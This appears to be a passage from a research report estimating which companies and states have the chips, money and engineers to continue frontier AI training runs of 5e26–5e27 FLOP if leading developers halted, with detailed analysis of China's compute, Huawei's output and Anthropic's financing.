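Traders don't always declare what they ship. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A customs-based share can therefore include some smuggled chips that the importer declared on arrival and miss others.

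Customs data also can't show who uses the chips. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, the hardware counts towards Malaysia's share.

### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tried in April 2026 to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, wherever it was. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria arrived at about 2.8 million H100e from four sources:

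| Source of chips | H100e (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Filings of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Simulation based on indictments and press reports |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |
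| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the 90% range for the total should be somewhat narrower.

Much of the computing power that China has imported legally is poorly suited to training. Nearly half of it comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its export limits in October 2023. Chinese customers bought almost 1.5 million H20s, but each has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 has fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models. The H800 is much better for training, but Chinese customers bought only about 116,000 before the US banned its sale to China. Together, these H800s would fall short of the 146,000 H100e needed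 to finish a 5e26 FLOP run in 100 days.

Huawei made nearly four-fifths of the domestic computing capacity. Its 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips amount to about 700,000 H100e. At least nine smaller makers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, made the rest. ChinaTalk is more confident in this count than in the figures for smuggling and rental, but notes that nobody outside China has properly tested whether the chips perform as advertised.

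### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates more smuggling than ChinaTalk does, with a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch estimates the total separately at each stage.

At the export end, prosecutors and journalists have alleged that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or were bound for China. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raises it to allow for undetected cases. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but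 considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

Working from the buyers' side, Epoch multiplies the estimated number of black-market dealers in China by their estimated sales and gets a median of 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both rest partly on guesses and on some of the same news reports.

ChinaTalk's lower figure comes mainly from assuming fewer of the powerful Blackwell chips. The estimate is also quite sensitive to news. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. Trade documents alone reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, and thought this almost certainly understated the true volume.

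A count of smuggled chips overstates how much they would add to a frontier run. Many dealers sell in small lots, and one told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Nvidia also won't service a smuggled cluster. A few very large diversions could still have supplied a serious training cluster, but there is no public evidence of a cluster with 100,000 smuggled chips.

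### Rented chips

Renting is the largest and least certain of ChinaTalk's four sources. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips the leading American developers use. About 9 million remain for rent, and the upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rent them all. The lower bound counts only rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to this.

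The known deals are large. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that would be about 38,000 H100e. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Delays in communication between China and distant data centres seem unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk argued in April that they might. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with one another, but engineers in China only need to send instructions and check on progress. A reader made much the same objection to ChinaTalk's argument and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

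ChinaTalk now counts rented clusters among China's best training hardware. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) estimates that they provide about a fifth of all Chinese computing but a third of what is usable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. It defines computing usable for frontier training as clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October, and their tenants are probably Chinese.

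These shares imply that China had about 3.6 million H100e usable for frontier training in November and about 6 million in total. That total is more than twice the April estimate, which used data up to the end of 2025. Huawei's whole output in 2026 would account for less than a third of the increase, so some of it probably comes from the new method. ChinaTalk calls its new figures illustrative, and 6 million is too uncertain to base a count on.

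### Two checks on the total

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's supply from the computing its AI services need. He estimated that running models for users takes 237,000 H100e around the clock. Since these chips work only about 55% of the time, China would need 431,000 of them, plus another 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment and divided the total by 0.2, which gave 2.8 million. This is almost exactly Zakaria's figure, though the two hadn't shared their numbers beforehand.

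The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, and that range alone would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. He acknowledges that much of the calculation is guesswork.

Corvino's training estimate is more useful here. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised this by half because he suspected underreporting, and scaled it up to cover five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and various state bodies. This gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. A single run of 5e26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100e-hours under the standard assumptions. If he is roughly right, all Chinese developers together used less computing for training in a year than one repeat of Grok 4 would need. But the estimate reflects how they used their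 chips, and they could use them differently if they saw a chance to take the lead.

China had 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1.59e21 operations a second) of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a Chinese government speech that a reader of ChinaTalk's April article pointed to. If this refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk believes are physically in China. The total would be half as many H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit numbers.

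### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for China's share of AI computing vary from about 5% to about 14%, mostly because they include different chips. Epoch's estimates imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the share to 9%. ChinaTalk also includes rented chips and reaches 14%.

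The lowest figure, King's "less than 5%", measures the chips China is projected to own in 2026 against those the US owns, not against the world total.

Smaller differences come from the data. Epoch AI's sales estimates cover only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei, while ChinaTalk attributes another 200,000 H100e to the others, a difference of one percentage point. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used one of Epoch's lists of known computing clusters and found 10.8% of 16-bit capacity in China. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), such figures for China are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

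Rented chips count toward an actor's ability to train a frontier model only as long as their owners keep renting them out. If the owners stopped, China would be left with about 9% of the world's chips.

### What one Chinese site could do

Satellite images give better evidence of whether many chips are in one place, which national totals don't show. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, building by building. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can supply to them. Coloured smears over the cooling fans in the images show that the fans were turning when the satellite passed over, which suggests that the building was in use.

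The first building was operating by June 2025 with an estimated 19,000 H100e. A second followed in May 2026 and a third in August, bringing the site to about 81,000 H100e, with 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch expected a fourth building to start operating around 22 December and raise the total to 104,000. The next is due in 2028.

81,000 H100e would perform about 2.8e26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, assuming that Ascend chips, like the H100, process 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit speed. That is a little over half of the estimated 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, so the site would need six months for a run of that size. At 20% utilisation, which may be more realistic because Huawei's software is less mature, it would need a year, or a little over nine months with the fourth building. A run of 5e27 FLOP would take five years even at 40% utilisation.

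One site in China, Horinger, could therefore probably repeat the largest training run with a public compute estimate, but only slowly and by using all its chips. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger also needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, about two and a half times as much as Nvidia's GB200.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

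China's ability to go beyond one training run depends on how many new chips it can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Measured in H100e, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone were more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

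The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Without enough HBM, a processor is idle much of the time. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei is coping with the shortage by using slower memory and stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Half of its chips this year, about 750,000, are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, designed for the stage of running a model in which it processes the user's input. That stage needs less memory speed than generating the answer. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs that use stockpiled and smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 chips contain Chinese HBM, and a further 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Excluding the chips with slower memory, Huawei's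 output in 2026 is only about 500,000 H100e, and some of that will reach data centres after the end of the year.

The processors are also hard to make. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that only 26% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, are usable. The figure for Taiwan's TSMC is 90%.

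If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects it would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China's own factories could supply, which Epoch considers implausible, would raise that share to 11%. Even in an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, well below Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will add to the total, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

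Imports could change this quickly if Washington allowed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s, an improved version of the H100, would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed products to China, and Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Domestic factories can't make enough chips to replace those the companies are losing, and Tencent's total spending may fall.

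A frontier programme of 5e27 FLOP training runs needs at least 1.8 million H100e in its first year and several times that in its second, so domestic production of about a million a year won't support one.

### One company or the whole country

A 5e26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days needs only about 8% of the computing power that was physically in China at the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether any single company has that much.

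ByteDance probably has enough chips for a 5e26 run within 100 days, though most of them are outside China. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The data-centre company DayOne runs the two largest, and it gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer that is probably ByteDance. If the tracked sites hold at least 700,000 H100e, which is this year's growth alone, DayOne's two must hold at least 440,000. If ByteDance's share of those chips matches its share of the revenue, it has about 300,000 H100e there, enough for the run in about 50 days. That is a rough estimate, and ByteDance needs many of its chips for other work, such as choosing which videos to show on TikTok, but 150,000 H100e would still be enough to finish the run in about 100 days.

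These chips are vulnerable because a US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s.

Inside China, Huawei is the clearest candidate, since it owns the Horinger chips and makes more of them. The evidence for other companies is thinner. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If they were as fast as the Ascend 910C, they would be equivalent to about 38,000 H100s and could perform 1.3e26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Alibaba and Tencent have large cloud businesses and may well have enough chips, but none of the national estimates breaks the total down by company. In early November, Oracle cancelled Tencent's five-year lease of 100,000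 chips after US officials objected.

No Chinese company seems close to having enough for 5e27. ByteDance would need more than a year even with all 300,000 H100e in Johor.

The Chinese state could support a much larger training run by pooling the country's chips. ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 2.4 million H100e of computing power usable for frontier training, excluding rented chips. That is more than enough for a 5e27 FLOP run in 100 days at 40% utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the run would take about four months with 2.4 million H100e, or nine months with 1.1 million.

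China's AI chips are hard to use together because they come from Nvidia, Huawei and around ten other makers, and programs written for one maker's chips often don't run on another's. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, recently called this a major obstacle to flexible use of the country's AI computing, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. The chips are also widely scattered. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that by 2023 China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres under a state programme to expand computing across the country.

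Using only Huawei chips would avoid part of the problem. Huawei had delivered about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and the training-capable part of its 2026 output would bring the total to around 1.2 million once installed, just enough for a 5e27 FLOP run in nine months at 20% utilisation. The government would have to take nearly every suitable Ascend chip from its owner and link dozens of sites, and the software would have to work at a scale nobody has publicly demonstrated. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers. China could perhaps do this in an emergency, but it would have no Huawei chips left for the experiments that a frontier programme needs.

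### The rest of the world

If the US received 72% of the world's AI computing and China about 10%, all other countries received about 18%. At the end of 2025, seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX) owned about 78% of the world total, about 6 percentage points more than the share located in the US. If the ownership and customs estimates are both about right, these companies must own at least a third of the computing in those other countries.

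A country that hosts many AI chips may not be able to use them for its own training runs. Malaysia has some of the largest clusters outside the US, but foreign companies own or rent most of the known ones. To start a frontier run on those chips, Malaysia's government would have to seize them and then find people to use them. The US also now requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

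The Gulf states have the money, and their governments control the companies that buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. That is about 88,000 H100e per company, enough for a 5e26 run in five or six months if all the chips are installed. The UAE also has teams that train their own language models, though on a much smaller scale. The much larger Stargate UAE project is less relevant, because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Further growth in both countries depends on American licences, so the US government could prevent it if it supported a halt.

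Publicly owned machines in Europe and Japan are much smaller. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each comparable to an H100, and would need about 20 months for a 5e26 run. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 of the same chips, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100 H200s. Europe and Japan have ample technical skill, and France's Mistral trains large models commercially. But according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), traditional supercomputing powers such as Britain, Germany and Japan now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

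South Korea and India have both announced more chips than they had running at the last count. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply over 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and four of its largest companies over several years. If they are all Blackwells, they will equal more than 600,000 H100e. South Korea also has several domestic teams building large models, and it could become capable of a 5e26 run before the end of the decade, but the chips will belong to five different owners. India's government programme had gathered about 38,000 chips by late 2025, mostly by subsidising access to chips owned by private cloud companies. Even pooled, these would be far too few for a 5e26 run.

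The record of trained models is consistent with this. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) totals the estimated training compute of notable models by country, using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, and finds that the US and China account for nearly all of it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) likewise expects middle powers to have trouble building independent AI industries.

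### The US government

The US government could become an actor even if every American company stopped, but its own machines have limited capacity. El Capitan, the supercomputer it uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision. El Capitan alone would need about eleven months for a training run of 5e26 FLOP.

The US government's authority over other people's chips matters more than the chips it owns. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, and the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies put government orders first. With that power, or with a large enough budget, the government could take over capacity that a halt had left idle and hire the engineers who used to work on it. It could then support a frontier programme on a scale no other government could match. Whether it would want to depends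 on why the companies had stopped. If it had ordered the halt to prevent a catastrophe, it would have little reason to break it, but if it merely distrusted private companies, it might well continue the work itself.

### How many states have enough chips

Two states, the US and China, control enough chips for a training run of 5e26 FLOP. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could also have enough if all their licensed chips are running. Only the US has enough for a programme of 5e27 runs, though China could perhaps manage one by pooling its chips for most of a year. Among Chinese companies, ByteDance and Huawei can probably manage a 5e26 run, and Alibaba and Tencent possibly can, but none can manage 5e27. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, Huawei is the only one for which there is good public evidence of enough computing power for a 5e26 run, which would take it between five months and a year.

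## Who can pay and who has the engineers: company accounts and employment data

An actor short of chips can buy or rent more if it has the money, but even one with plenty of chips needs people who have trained large models before. Money is easier to measure than experience because several developers had to publish their accounts when they went public in 2026.

### What a frontier programme costs in a year

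OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Part of this money pays for serving customers, which an actor that only wanted to advance the frontier could skip. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing went to R&D. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing that year, $4.1 billion of it for R&D. If those shares still hold, each firm now spends roughly $25 billion a year on computing for R&D. The true figure may well be lower, because both firms have far more customers than in 2025.

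Chip counts give a similar answer. OpenAI's fleet should average a little over 3 million H100e in 2026, so $50 billion is about $15,000 per H100e for the year. A programme that makes one 5e27 FLOP run a year needs 1.8 to 4.2 million H100e and would cost $27 billion to $63 billion. The lower end is close to what the leaders seem to be spending. A programme of 5e26 FLOP runs would cost a tenth as much, and a single 5e26 FLOP run, without the experiments, would cost about $600 million.

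If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, costs will grow about 3.4-fold a year. A programme that costs $27 billion in its first year would then need about $90 billion in its second. An actor with $30 billion to spend could pay for the first year but not the second.

Buying the chips takes even more money at the start. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. One gigawatt can power enough Nvidia GB200s to provide about 1.2 million H100e of compute, so the smallest fleet for a 5e27 programme would cost nearly $60 billion to buy.

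Renting spreads the cost over years, but flexible leases are expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* describes this as a main cause of the quarter's operating loss, which followed a quarterly profit of nearly $1 billion. A newcomer that needed capacity quickly would also have to choose between committing for many years and paying more.

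### How Anthropic financed commitments beyond its revenue

In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

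A company created for the deal, rather than Anthropic itself, borrowed most of this money. It can borrow up to $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

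Broadcom's promise makes the debt cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support. Investors in the unsupported part are also repaid last, so the promise explains only part of the gap. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres that Anthropic will use through a cloud company, Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

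By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Some of its suppliers are also investors. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion, and perhaps $20 billion more, when Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing. In November, Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. These companies help Anthropic pay because it spends much of the money with them.

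### Whether lenders would stay after a halt

Anthropic could keep paying its commitments for some time without training new models. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion before the November share sale, from which Anthropic expected about $85 billion more.

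The commitments would be harder to cover later. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That leaves nearly $120 billion a year to pay after September 2027, and revenue would have to grow by about 70% to cover it.

Revenue might grow that much without better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while if progress stopped, as more people adopted existing models. That is plausible if every developer stops, but if a competitor carries on, customers can switch to it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models having become less impressive relative to OpenAI's. A year without a new model would be a much bigger handicap, so Anthropic's lenders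 face more risk if it stops alone than if every developer stops.

A halt wouldn't immediately cut off the chip owners' income either. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier total of at least $518 billion in Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Cloud providers could therefore collect payment for idle chips for years and wouldn't need to rush to find new customers.

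Chip suppliers would be keener to find replacements, because they need to sell new chips. Broadcom supports Anthropic's debt to sell more hardware, and it could do the same for another developer. But lenders would want the developer to have revenue. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every dedicated model developer had less than $1 billion in annual revenue in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's debt-financed buildout was about five and a half times its annualised revenue when it announced the plan. At the same ratio, a developer with $1 billion in revenue could raise $5.5 billion, enough for a year or two of 5e26 runs but far too little for a 5e27 programme.

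Lenders would also have to consider whether the cause of the leaders' halt might also stop the borrower. Investors can lose confidence quickly. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, investors doubted that American firms could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2026). A halt by Nvidia's most prominent users could easily be a bigger shock. A small developer probably couldn't get the easy credit of early 2026 in the months after a halt, when it would most need to borrow.

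### Who else could pay

The big technology companies depend much less on such guarantees. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A 5e27 programme would cost 4% to 8% of the projected 2026 total.

However, they have little cash to spare. Epoch expected capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to fund further growth from savings or borrowing. Some of their investment also depends on demand from the leaders. Anthropic alone agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). If the leaders stopped, Google might well cut its investment plans, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta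 could still pay for a frontier programme from their other businesses.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. That would cover the first year of a 5e27 programme but not the second, unless it earned or borrowed more. It already owns many of the chips it would need. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a lease that either side can cancel. If Anthropic gave up the lease, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in income but could use the leased chips itself.

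China's developers earn much less. Six leading Chinese AI firms make about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. The two American firms were earning about $105 billion a year between them in August, so the six together may earn around $10 billion. The listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, also called Zhipu, give their costs in detail. Epoch AI sets them beside estimates for Anthropic:

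| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai put 45% and 59% of their spending into R&D compute, compared with 42% at Anthropic, but they had far less to spend. One 5e26 FLOP training run would cost about as much as both companies' total spending in these periods, and they were already spending roughly six and twelve times their revenue. Both have raised money since, but they would need many times their 2025 budgets to run a frontier programme.

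China's largest technology companies can fund training with income from their other businesses. ByteDance also obtained a $30 billion loan in September 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The loan alone would cover the first year of a 5e27 programme at the low estimate, if ByteDance could get the chips. Alibaba and Tencent have large businesses in online shopping, games and advertising and could afford a programme of 5e26 runs. DeepSeek plans a major order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, which suggests it expects to have the money, but Huawei's shortage of components may delay delivery.

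### How many people it takes

A company of fewer than a thousand people can build a frontier model. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4. Anthropic had about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Both figures include lawyers, salespeople and managers. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 authors.

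Anthropic had grown to 5,300 employees by September 2026, but a newcomer would need fewer researchers than such headcounts suggest. Frontier companies have been advertising many more jobs in sales and related work, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Staff also cost much less than chips. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in a recent quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock.

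AI tools may reduce how many people frontier training needs. In September, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Still, if the leaders kept selling their models during a halt, a small team elsewhere could use the same tools.

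The people who invent new methods seem to work at far fewer companies than the people who can copy them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with developing modern language models, the scaling laws used to train them, and reasoning models. Yet several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing. Inventing a method takes rarer talent than repeating one, so more teams could match the leaders' last models than could continue their research.

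### Whether money can buy experienced staff

American laboratories pay much more than Chinese ones. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch's Anson Ho guesses that pay is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers also move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral, and in the other direction.

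Shares do more than salaries to keep employees at the leading developers. Hill.com, which tracks private shareholdings, estimates that after Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees held stock worth over $1 million, and around 600 held over $100 million. *Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, relays these estimates from CNN. Hill.com's founder also said very few people left Anthropic. Hiring a team away from a successful developer is therefore extremely expensive.

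In 2025, Meta tried to take the lead in AI by spending heavily to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for its new Superintelligence Labs. It also paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it was still too early to judge the results. That autumn, more than a year after the hiring began, OpenAI and Anthropic still had the most capable models.

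Elon Musk's xAI is a better test than Meta of whether money can buy entry, because Meta already had an experienced laboratory and plenty of chips. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories, and by February 2025 it had trained Grok 3, the first known model to use more than 1e26 FLOP in training. With enough money and a core of experienced people, a newcomer could reach the largest scale in about two years, and perhaps sooner if the leaders had stopped and their engineers were looking for work.

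### Where the engineers would go

Many engineers can threaten to leave a company together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave with him, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within days and the staff stayed. A firm that wanted to continue after a halt could make a similar offer. California, where most of Anthropic's staff work, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, although employees who leave can't take trade secrets with them.

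Some engineers would stay at the leading companies, which would still need them if they kept serving customers. Many employees would also lose valuable shares by leaving. At the end of June, Anthropic's staff held options with paper gains of $98 billion, nearly half of which had not yet vested and so couldn't be exercised. Employees would have less reason to stay if a halt caused the share price to fall. Others might not want to continue frontier training elsewhere, though the employees' petition for an international slowdown doesn't show how many would turn down a job at a firm that kept training.

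Those who left could also start companies. The most successful example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which has since raised $141 billion and overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, each founded a start-up that had raised at least $2 billion by mid-2025 without releasing a product. That much money would pay for about three training runs of 5e26 FLOP, but not for a year of the experiments needed to prepare for them. Well-known researchers can therefore raise enough money to begin, but to sustain a programme they would need revenue or a much richer backer, as Anthropic did.

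Most engineers who wanted to continue would probably join Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft or Amazon, which have the chips and can pay well. If those firms joined the halt too, the engineers would have to choose among start-ups, Nvidia, governments and foreign companies. Chinese companies would have to raise their pay a lot to attract many of them, though some Chinese researchers in the US might return home if the US had no frontier work left for them.

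### How many actors have both money and staff

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Google and Meta would have the money and staff for a programme of 5e27 FLOP training runs. SpaceX has the staff and enough money for the first year. Microsoft and Amazon have the money but would need to strengthen their laboratories, which the halt could make easier. That gives three actors at the start and perhaps five after some hiring. Nvidia is a possible sixth, since it is very profitable and already trains its own models.

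All six of these companies have the money and engineers for a single 5e26 run, as do ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which makes nine. DeepSeek and Moonshot have capable teams but might need a backer. MiniMax and Z.ai couldn't have afforded such a run on their 2025 budgets. Among states, the US and China have enough money and could draw on experienced engineers at home. The Gulf states have the money but would have to recruit most of the staff abroad.

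## Who has trained models near the frontier: the record of releases

A company can have chips, money and engineers and still fail to train a good model. A released model is better evidence of ability because it shows that the developer has done the whole job at least once. But most public figures for training compute are estimates, and few cover models from 2026.

### Developers above 1e25 FLOP

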